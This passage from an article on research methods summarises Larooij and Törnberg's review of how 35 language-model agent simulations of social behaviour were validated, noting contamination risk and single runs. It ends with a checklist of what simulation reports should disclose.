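Larooij and Törnberg's review shows how far common practice has fallen short of these standards. They searched a publication database in March 2025, followed up references, and selected 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted to simulate human social behaviour. They recorded how each study validated its simulation. Some studies used more than one main check.

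| Check | Main check | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 14 | 6 |
| Judgement by people or a language model | 12 | 2 |
| Comparison with human data | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with other simulations | 2 | 5 |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 |

All 35 studies attempted some validation, but 15 relied only on subjective judgments of plausibility. The most common check, resemblance to a known pattern, is especially open to contamination because the model's training data probably describes the pattern. About half the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg see as progress over older agent-based models. But many of these tested something other than the mechanism of interest, such as whether posts sounded natural.

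Most of the studies ran their simulation only once. Larooij and Törnberg partly blame the cost, but their estimates suggest that small studies could have afforded more runs. They estimate that a simple run with 100 agents cost about $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, so 30 runs would have cost about $150, or about $3,000 on GPT-4.1.

One person classified all the studies, and the search predates much of the work on robustness and contamination, so current practice may be better.

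### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a simulation only if its report includes:

- the exact claim, its intended use, and the people and situations it covers
- the model version, settings and full prompts, and how the program handled unreadable replies
- every model and prompt the researchers tried, including those they rejected, and the data they used to choose between them
- the source of the human data, who took part, and any differences between their rules and the agents'
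- the outcomes, tolerances and tests that the researchers fixed before the first run
- the number of independent runs, and the variation between runs and between agents
- the changes in wording, design and payoffs that they tested, the size of each effect, and the important changes they did not test
- results for cases that played no part in fitting the agents, next to those of a simple baseline
- the code and complete transcripts, which is where Bin Tareaf found the first sign of the flaw in the naming game
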